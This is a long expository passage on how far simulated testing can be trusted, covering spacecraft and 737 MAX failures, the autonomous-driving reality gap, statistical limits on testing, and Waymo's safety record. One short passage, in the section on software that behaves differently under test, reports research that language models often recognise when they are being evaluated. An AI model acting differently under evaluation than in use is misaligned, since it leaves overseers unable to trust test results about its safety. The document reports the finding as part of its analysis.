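After separating from its Atlas V rocket, Starliner was supposed to fire its engines at set times to reach a stable orbit. The capsule should have read the time from the rocket's computer during the final countdown, when the rocket sets the correct launch time, but a coding error made it do so earlier. The clock reading dated from nearly 11 hours before launch, according to NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020), an update that includes the first findings on Starliner.

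Boeing tested Starliner's software one part of the mission at a time. Its joint simulations with United Launch Alliance, which makes the rocket, ended when the capsule separated. The error would have shown shortly afterwards, at an engine firing that depended on the capsule's clock and was due about half an hour after lift-off. John Mulholland, who managed the programme at Boeing, acknowledged this in Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, but denied that the team had taken shortcuts. A single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours, and the engineers thought it more logical to split the mission up. They also did not recognise how much depended on the clock.

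On 20 December 2019, the uncrewed Starliner capsule separated from its rocket but did not fire its engines, because its clock showed that the time to do so had passed hours earlier. Controllers had trouble getting commands through to the capsule. By the time they had put it into orbit, it had used too much fuel to reach the space station. It landed safely in New Mexico two days later.

NASA and Boeing's joint review produced 80 recommendations. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) reports that 21 of them concern testing and simulation. One is to run an end-to-end test before every flight with as much real flight hardware as possible, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020).

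Boeing adopted full mission rehearsals for its Starliner capsule. Ex Terra JSC's *Software Milestone Achieved by Starliner Team* reports runs of more than 100 hours before the second uncrewed flight and again before the first flight with astronauts, to test whether the software, communications and crew procedures worked together. The thrusters still had trouble on the crewed flight in 2024, and NASA brought the capsule back without its two astronauts. The warning had come from real flights and physical tests. Thrusters had also failed on both uncrewed flights, according to The Space Review, and tests before 2019 had shown that they might exceed their qualified temperature limits.

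### The 737 MAX: a wrong model of human response

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS was designed to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the reading stayed high after the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS would push the nose down again a few seconds later.

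Boeing used a flight simulator to study how pilots would cope if MCAS activated by mistake. Engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would have. The company assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the controls, correct the stabiliser and, if necessary, switch off the motor that drives it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the fault most relevant to the accidents, a false reading from the angle sensor. Boeing had simulated only the stabiliser movement that such a reading would cause. A false reading also makes the control column shake and sets off airspeed and altitude warnings, so a crew in flight could face several confusing problems rather than the one clear problem that the simulator pilots had to diagnose.

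On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The previous evening, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. Pilots could therefore recover, but Boeing could not count on every crew doing so.

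On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. That crew did switch off the motor, but at high speed they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died.

Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Those assumptions also helped justify using a single sensor, since a false reading seemed tolerable if pilots would reliably deal with it. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for every alert a fault can set off when they estimate how pilots will respond, and that regulators develop better ways to check those estimates. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.

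### Which of these failures could simulation have caught?

Simulated testing sometimes misses a fault because nobody ran an available test that would have revealed it. This is a limit of practice, which more time, money or care can overcome. A limit of principle would remain even with unlimited runs, because the simulator does not contain whatever causes the failure.

| Case | Cause | What could have exposed the fault in simulation | Kind of limit |
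|---|---|---|---|
| Starliner | Test never run end to end | Continuing the run past separation | Practice |
| Hakuto-R | Assumption that lapsed after testing | Accurate terrain along the new route | Practice |
| Schiaparelli | Phenomenon missing from the model | Parachute area oscillation, or a saturated sensor | Mixed |
| 737 MAX | Wrong model of human response | A false sensor reading, with all its alerts and ordinary crews | Mixed |

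Starliner is the clearest case of a failure that simulated testing could have prevented. Boeing already had the software, the simulator and the flight plan, and NASA found that the test process had missed the defects "despite their detectability". Hakuto-R is similar, because orbiting spacecraft had already mapped the Moon in detail, including the crater rim.

Schiaparelli is harder to classify because ESA's parachute model left out the motion that led to the failure, but NASA engineers had published a paper on their own parachute models in 2013, three years before the launch. When they applied their model to Schiaparelli, a significant number of runs produced rotation too fast for the sensor. ESA's team lacked knowledge that other engineers had, which is a less fundamental problem than if nobody had known about the motion.

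ESA had cancelled a physical test of the parachute, a high-altitude drop, but the inquiry concluded that it would not have revealed the problem either. The drop would have taken place below the speed of sound, and the violent parachute forces grow rapidly above about 1.4 times that speed.

One of the inquiry's recommendations suggests a way around part of the limit of principle: adding a simple model in which a force of varying strength and direction pulls on the lander. Engineers could then see how the software copes with violent motion without predicting how a parachute would produce it. They also knew that the motion sensor had a maximum reading, so they could have asked what the software would do when the sensor reached it. Someone still has to think of the question, but a sensor can give a bad reading in far fewer ways than there are causes of bad readings.

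This method is less useful for testing how people react. Boeing could have simulated the false reading and all the alerts, and more varied crews would have shown more accurately how pilots respond. But pilots in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong, unlike pilots on a routine flight. Barwise's view that users are much harder to model than machines applies even to tests with real users.

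Simulation had also exposed a danger in MCAS, but this did not lead to a safer design. A US congressional inquiry reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. More realistic simulators are of little use if engineers do not follow up the worst results. Both this result and the high rotation rates in Schiaparelli's simulations were available years before the crashes.

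### Hindsight and selection

ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reports that after the Schiaparelli crash, engineers fed the erroneous sensor data into a simulation of the control system and reproduced the failure. This confirmed the explanation, but the engineers already knew which fault they were looking for. Before the flight, they might not have picked that input from the many possible ones.

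One way to correct for hindsight is to ask whether a recommended test would have made sense to someone who didn't know about the fault. Running a mission from start to finish clearly would have, and so would checking that altitude is never negative. Modelling the oscillation of a parachute's area would have seemed obvious only to someone who knew the research on supersonic parachutes.

The four cases also can't show how often simulated testing fails. This section includes them because something went wrong, so in each case the tests had missed a fault or engineers had not acted on it. Estimating a failure rate would also require counting the systems that passed similar tests and then worked.

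Even that count would miss some flaws, because a mission can succeed despite them. The Schiaparelli inquiry thought the landing would probably have succeeded if the warning flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, as the engineers believed it would. In that case, it added, probably nobody would ever have found the other problems, including the poor parachute model.

Faults that engineers catch in testing rarely lead to a public inquiry, so the public record understates what testing achieves. For example, the spacecraft errors that Lutz studied were all found in testing. In a well-documented case from Starliner's 2019 flight, simulation caught a dangerous fault before it could do harm.

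After the clock error, engineers searched the rest of the software for similar problems. Shortly before re-entry, the capsule was due to discard its service module, which carries the main engines. The module's thrusters needed one set of instructions while it was attached and another after it separated, and the software contained only the first. Spaceflight Now reports that the module could have struck the capsule and damaged its heat shield.

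Boeing had tested this part of the software before launch, but the software stand-in it used for the thruster controller had the same fault. The real controller was in New Mexico for engine tests at the time. It was back in the laboratory by the time Starliner flew, so engineers could use it to repeat the sequence while the capsule was in orbit. They found the error and sent up a correction before the capsule began its return.

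## How well do simulated results carry over to operation?

The reality gap, the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one, can mislead engineers. Software may pass tests that it would fail on the road because the simulator is easier than the real world, which gives developers false confidence. It may also fail tests that it would pass on the road, because the simulator is harder than the real world or just different from it. These false alarms waste engineers' time and may lead them to change software that was working. Both errors appear in the published experiments, sometimes for the same car on the same track.

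### Where the gap comes from

Much of the gap begins with the sensors. A simulated camera image comes from a three-dimensional model of the scene, which may lack the glare, dirt and background clutter of a real photograph. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco compared simulated and real images from a small model car. Simulated pictures of obstacles scored only 0.21 on a measure of structural similarity, on which identical images score 1. But this score doesn't show whether the driving software will respond differently to the simulated images. In a 2026 mapping study of research on the gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues note that real and synthetic inputs can look alike and still produce different responses in a neural network.

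Other road users are difficult to model because they react to the test vehicle. Engineers can replay vehicles from recorded traffic, but *Beyond Simulation* (2025) points out that a replayed vehicle can't leave its recorded path, which makes its behaviour more aggressive. If the software brakes for a cyclist whom the human driver in the recording passed without slowing, a real driver behind would probably brake too. The replayed car instead hits the test vehicle from behind, and the engineers record a crash that would not have happened. Simulated drivers who always give way would cause the opposite error, hiding crashes that would happen on the road.

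The simulated car may also move differently from the real one. When the researchers sent identical commands to the model car and its simulated copy, the real car travelled 2.87 metres in three seconds and the simulated one went 0.87 metres further. The simulated car turned with an average radius of about 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car needed 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the simulator was calibrated on right turns, which would explain why it matched them more closely than left turns.

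Software takes time to compute, and a simulator can hide this delay if it runs on a faster computer than the car's or pauses the simulated world until the software has finished. At 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so even a short delay may decide whether it hits a pedestrian. The mapping study found only two projects that tried to reproduce the timing of the car's computer.

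The same simulated test can give different results from one run to the next. Programmers call such tests flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several processes running at once) among the causes. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that the driving simulator CARLA has this problem and also does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles appeared. Two runs with the same settings may therefore contain different traffic without the engineers knowing.

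Estimates of flakiness vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 percent of test cases were flaky, depending on what counted as a failure. A later study by Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). Flakiness is separate from the reality gap but makes the gap harder to measure, because one simulated run and one real run may differ by chance.

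### The same scenarios, simulated and real

The most direct way to measure the gap between simulated and real-world results is to run a scenario in simulation and then stage it physically. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in an early study with a full-size car, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They used a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, at a test site in California, and built a detailed virtual copy of the site from laser scans and photographs.

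In the test scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. A program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. A test counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. About 2 percent of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe.

The researchers repeated seven simulated cases on the track with a pedestrian dummy. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but close to unsafe cases, and two had been comfortably safe. The two unsafe cases were also unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The five safe cases stayed safe in 14 of 15 runs. In the other run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

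These figures are encouraging for using simulation to choose track tests. Ninety-eight percent of the simulated tests were safe, so track tests chosen at random would probably have found far fewer problems. But 14 out of 15 is not a general success rate for simulated passes, because the researchers picked the cases by hand from a single scenario.

The track runs also differed a lot from one another. In five runs of one case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, partly because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To separate such errors from those of the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings from the track. They measured the worst mismatch between two paths, counting one metre the same as one second. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on this scale, while repeated simulations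 of the same run differed by 1 to 4. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

In their 2025 model-car experiments, Lambertenghi and colleagues went further in tracing where the mismatch came from. They tested two driving systems on an indoor track with two obstacles. One was a single neural network that had learned from 50 laps of real driving to turn camera images into driving commands. The other was modular, with separate programs to detect obstacles using a depth sensor, plan a path and follow it.

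The researchers ran each system in simulation and in reality, and also in two mixed set-ups. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved around the track while its software received simulated sensor data. In the mixed-reality tests, the software received live data from the car's own sensors, with virtual obstacles added. Neither system failed on an easy layout in any set-up. The other results, counting a collision or a departure from the lane as a failure, were:

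| Driving system and setting | Real | Simulated | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, harder layout | 0 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, harder layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

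On the harder layout, simulation predicted failures of the neural network that did not occur in reality and missed real failures of the modular system. Engineers could not have corrected for this by assuming the simulator was generally too strict or too lenient, because the direction of the error depended on the software. The network was trained on real photographs, so the simulated images differed from its training data. The real background in the second room was unfamiliar, and the simulator did not reproduce what made it difficult.

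The modular system failed because it detected obstacles late. When the researchers gave it the obstacles' true positions, the real car completed all eight runs. The problem had not appeared in simulation because the depth sensor worked too well there. The experiment with true positions matters because there were few runs. If the real and simulated failure rates were the same, a split as uneven as 4 failures in 8 runs against 0 in 8 would occur about 8 percent of the time.

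The mixed-reality results matched the real ones in every row, but that set-up used a physical car and mostly real sensor data, which makes it the most expensive alternative to a fully real test. The study used a scale-model car, simple tracks and a simulator that was not photorealistic. The researchers think these conditions may have widened the gap between simulated and real results. They expect similar problems, to a different degree, with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but did not test either.

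### How often do researchers compare verdicts?

Experiments of this kind make up a small part of the research. For the 2026 mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues began with 4,195 publications and kept 235 that measured or tried to reduce the reality gap in automated driving tests. About 76 percent of these proposed a way to reduce it. Only 34 studies measured safety outcomes, such as collisions, near misses or failed tests, while 107 compared sensor data or the results of perception software.

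Some kind of check was included in 94 percent of the studies, but the check often concerns something other than the test result. Researchers may show that their simulated images have become more realistic without showing that the simulated car now brakes in the same runs as a real car would. They may also improve the camera model while leaving the simulated drivers as unrealistic as before.

According to the mapping study, realistic test content does not show that simulated and physical tests reach the same verdict. A test can use real recordings, real hardware or a digital twin (a virtual copy of a particular system) and still give the wrong result. The researchers want future studies to pair simulated runs with physical ones and report all four combinations of pass and fail, so that readers can distinguish false confidence from false alarms. Their count covers only peer-reviewed work in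 English since 2018, and companies may have better unpublished evidence.

### When simulators disagree

Running a scenario in a second simulator is much cheaper than staging it on a track, but the two simulators often give different results. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes tests of a pedestrian detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In 45 scenarios, the detector failed in PreScan but worked in Pro-SiVIC. In another 106, the car and the pedestrian were so much further apart in Pro-SiVIC that the situation was no longer dangerous.

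In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. When they searched for failures using a single simulator, only 47 percent of the failures, on average, also occurred in the others. Their method, which runs each test in two simulators during the search and favours tests on which the two agree, raised the figure to 70 percent.

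Sorokin and colleagues call a failure "valid" if it occurs in every simulator, and they assume that it then reflects a real defect. This is a reasonable way to rule out the quirks of one simulator, but simulators can also agree because they leave out the same thing, and none of the tests used a physical car. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) had earlier proposed combining two simulators to predict failures. The combination did better than either simulator alone, but the researchers checked its predictions against a digital twin of a small car, which is itself a simulation.

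### Learned world models as simulators

In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly turned to a different kind of simulator called a learned world model, a neural network trained largely on recorded driving. Given the recent camera images and the car's next action, it generates the images that should follow. Developers don't have to build the street by hand, and the images can look much more realistic than conventional computer graphics.

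*ReSim* (2025) notes that researchers cannot feasibly record a wide variety of dangerous driving in the real world, so it adds simulated data. Testers need to know what happens when a car swerves towards a barrier, but a model trained only on ordinary driving has few examples of this. The mapping study also points out that matching recordings well does not prove accuracy once the software leaves the recorded path. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) nevertheless describes open-loop tests, in which a model predicts what comes next in a recording, as the most common starting point for evaluation.

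*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, questions the assumption that a higher score for video realism means a better simulator. Some researchers therefore test a generated world by running driving software in it. *WorldLens* (2025) scores how far the software gets and how well it avoids collisions, and treats a high score as a sign that the world behaves realistically. But the software would also score well in a world where other drivers always make way. Another measure in *WorldLens* avoids this problem by comparing the paths that software plans from generated videos with those it plans from real ones.

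*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a comparison of the same kind. A planning program decided whether to go or stop using real camera frames and the simulation's versions of them, and its decisions matched on 99.0 percent of frames. That is impressive, but small rates of disagreement on single frames can add up over a whole drive. The program makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, or about 38 times in a 20-second scenario. If 1 percent of those decisions differed, independently of each other, about 31 percent of scenarios would contain at least one difference. This is not an estimate of how often test verdicts would change, because many of the differences would be harmless and real errors probably cluster in difficult moments.

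The closest published evidence on verdicts comes from a developer, the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of the company's driving software in a learned simulator and in real vehicles. The versions ranked in the same order in both for dangerous lane changes and late braking. The published correlations are −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because a higher score in one test means fewer problems in the other. With only six versions, though, a measured correlation strength of 0.84 is compatible with a true strength anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. A simulator can also rank versions correctly while missing a failure that all of them share. Xiaomi's result therefore supports using the simulator to choose between versions more than using it to decide whether any of them is safe.

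### What passes and failures tell an engineer

The two kinds of error need separate attention, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose the software would fail 20 of 1,000 scenarios in reality. In simulation, it fails 80 percent of those 20 and 5 percent of the 980 it would pass in reality.

| | Would fail in reality | Would pass in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 16 | 49 | 65 |
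| Passes in simulation | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The software fails 65 scenarios in simulation, but only 16 of those failures are real. It passes the other 935 in simulation, but would fail 4 of them in reality. Simulation and reality therefore agree in 947 scenarios, or 94.7 percent. A useless simulator in which the software passed every test would agree in 980, all but the 20 real failures. When real failures are rare, a single figure for agreement is a poor measure of how well a simulator predicts them.

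Engineers can find the false alarms by repeating all 65 simulated failures on a track. After half a day of setup, Fremont and colleagues completed about 25 runs in another half-day with a team of about eight. The missed failures are much harder to find. If engineers repeated the scenarios that passed in simulation on the track in random order, they would need about 187 tests on average to reach the first of the four missed failures, even if each real failure showed up on the first attempt.

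Running the simulator more often will not find the four scenarios if they share a cause that the simulator leaves out, for the reason Smith gave. For example, a low sun might dazzle the real camera in all four, while the simulator has no model of glare. Changing the pedestrian's speed or coat colour would then make no difference, because the simulated camera would get a clear picture every time.

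Repetition helps reveal failures that the simulator can produce. If a timing problem occurs in one simulated run out of ten, 50 repeats have a 99.5 percent chance of revealing it. But Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that test results are not independent evidence if the tests share a modelling error. The 935 passes therefore provide no evidence about glare, however varied the scenarios are in other ways.

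To find the four failures, engineers need a test that doesn't have the same omission. They could drive a real car towards a low sun, use a second simulator that models glare, or degrade the simulated images without first identifying a possible cause, much as the Schiaparelli inquiry suggested pulling on the lander with an arbitrary force. The example doesn't show how often drivers meet a low sun.

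### Equal scores, different behaviour

Software that learns from data creates a further problem, even if the simulator is perfect for every scenario tested. Developers train a neural network by adjusting millions of internal numbers until its outputs fit the training examples. Many different settings of those numbers fit about equally well, and the one that training produces depends partly on chance, such as the network's random starting values. Developers then test the network on examples they kept out of training. Two networks can get the same score on those examples and still behave differently on inputs that the examples don't represent.

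D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Underspecification here means that the training data and training goal do not determine which of many networks will result, not that a written rule is missing. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The classifiers had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied more than ten times as much on pixelated versions. The researchers found similar differences in software for detecting eye disease when they tested it on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

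In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many models and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on new kinds of data too. Teney, Lin and colleagues reported exceptions in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), finding cases in which the models that did best on familiar data did worse on new data. A good score on familiar data is therefore useful evidence about most models, but developers can't assume that the model with the highest score will work best in use.

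Simulated test results for one trained version of a system may not carry over to the next. Suppose developers retrain a car's pedestrian detector with the same method and data, and it passes the same 1,000 scenarios as before. The old version may have recognised people in dim light mainly by their outline, and the new one mainly by the contrast of their clothing. If every simulated pedestrian has both a clear outline and contrasting clothes, the scenarios won't reveal this difference, but the two versions could perform differently on a foggy evening. Developers can look for such differences by training several versions and comparing them under harsher conditions than the usual tests, but they still have to choose those conditions.

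### Software that behaves differently under test

All these comparisons are based on the assumption that software follows the same rules in a test as in use, but the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars followed different ones. US regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, where a real car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected this test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software switched the emission controls fully on during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Such software is a defeat device under US law. Volkswagen said that about 11 million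 cars worldwide contained it, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

The false result came from small differences between the laboratory test and ordinary driving, such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. The cars, engines and exhaust gases were all real, so a poor model of them was not the cause. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on public roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit on rollers in the laboratory. They would have kept passing if the laboratory had repeated the same test schedule.

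Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests. But Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that AI models that generate text could often distinguish tests from ordinary use without being programmed to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as increasingly common.

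## How much testing would be enough?

Even if every test matched real use and the software behaved the same way in both, engineers would still have to decide how many tests to run. The number depends on how rare a failure they want to rule out. For fatal failures, it is usually more than anyone can run on the road before release.

### The rule of three

If software fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly ask for enough trials that software with an unacceptable p would have at most a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

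(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

n ≥ 3/p

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system's failure rate per trial is below a limit p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of one failure in 100 trials, the tester needs about 300 trials. The 95 percent means that a system at or above the limit would complete that many trials without a failure no more than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean the system has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit. If one failure occurs during the test, the tester needs about 4.7/p trials in total, and after two failures about 6.3/p.

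The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the software stays the same throughout, and that somebody notices every failure.

### One failure in a billion hours

For airliners, the most often quoted target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. To show that a system meets it, by the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. The target is less strict than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years (calculation cited in Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*), and an aircraft has many critical systems.

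Running more copies of a system at once shortens the test, but not enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, made this point in the same year, using a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. If a system just met this target, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

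Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Using test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini estimated the average time to the next failure at 289 time units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. This less than fourfold improvement took almost twelve times as much testing. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each showed up only once in every 5,000 years of running.

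Another approach is for three teams to write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, and the program runs every second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the voted system fails about once in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Without independence, a tester has to measure how often versions fail together, which again takes hundreds of thousands of years or more.

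In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Peter Bishop questions whether the software has to be that reliable. He accepts that testing can't demonstrate the levels that aviation needs. But he argues that people can still claim a higher level of safety if something outside the software can stop a failure from becoming an accident, and if engineers correct each fault once it appears in service. This works better when a fault first causes a near miss rather than a crash.

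### Miles without a death

Many people die on the roads, but deaths are rare per mile driven. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to this rate in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, and calculated that a test would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

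That mileage would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers, and only if nobody died. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to estimate the cars' failure rate to within 20 percent, and to show that the cars were better than human drivers if they were in fact 20 percent better. They required 95 percent confidence and, for the last calculation, an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

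| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Small improvements are the hardest to establish. If the cars reduced deaths by 5 percent instead of 20, demonstrating the improvement would take 215 billion miles of driving.

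A fleet larger than 100 cars would cover the distance faster. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, correctly calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But those cars would be on public roads among people who had not agreed to a test. Their mileage would help monitor a product already in use, but it would come too late to inform the decision to release it.

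### Where the mileage stands

One fleet has now driven nearly as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's lowest figure for deaths. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes in five metropolitan areas, regardless of fault, with an estimate for human drivers in the same places.

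The company publishes percentages and numbers of crashes avoided, some of which appear in Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The approximate counts behind them follow by arithmetic:

| Outcome | Reported reduction | Crashes avoided | Implied human benchmark | Implied Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,026 | about 185 |
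| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |

Chance can't explain either difference. Even for serious crashes, a count of three is statistically compatible with a true average of up to about eight, which would still be 87 percent below the benchmark. The benchmark is less solid, because human drivers often don't report minor crashes, while Waymo has to report every contact to the federal government. Clubic explains that the company therefore adjusts the human injury figures for 32 percent under-reporting. Without that adjustment, injury crashes would still be down by roughly three-quarters.

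An outside check by IIHS, the insurers' research body, gave a similar result. It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles that a reasonable person would report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The IIHS researchers decided case by case which crashes met that standard. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that only 22 percent of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles met it.

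In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study depends on mileage figures that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other companies don't have to disclose theirs, so nobody outside those companies can calculate comparable rates for them.

The record therefore supports a firm conclusion about injury crashes, for one company on the city streets where it operates, but not yet about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would produce about three deaths. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 5 percent chance of having none over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would only just meet the usual standard of proof. The national rate is also a rough guide, since it includes motorways and country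 roads. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

Critics dispute the comparison's meaning as well as its precision. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports an argument that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the gap may mainly show the value of good automatic braking. The argument matters to someone choosing between buying a modern car and riding in a driverless one, but not to whether the streets are safer with Waymo's cars than with current traffic.

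Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that aggregate dashboards can make unusual incidents seem less important. For example, the federal regulator NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus near children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists no crashes or injuries, so the incident doesn't count against Waymo in either row of the table. The agency still thought similar incidents had probably happened before, given how far the fleet had driven.

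### When the software changes

All these calculations treat the fleet as one system, but driverless cars get new software many times over the years. Waymo's cars drove their 271 million miles on a series of software versions. At the fleet's reported rate of just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about 16 months to collect 275 million miles on one unchanged version, and by then it would probably want to replace that version.

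Developers can't assume that a new version is at least as good as the old one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, with no limit on how much worse. The only direct way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the new version for a long time without trouble. Developers also can't assume that unchanged software will work as well in new surroundings, as Hakuto-R's designers found when the company moved its landing site.

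Throwing away all earlier evidence after each change would be just as unreasonable. Bayesian statistics offers a way to keep some of it. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a numerical statement of belief before the test, and updates it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior for a failure rate by two numbers, a and b, which act roughly like a failures in b hours of earlier experience. If the software then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is

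((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

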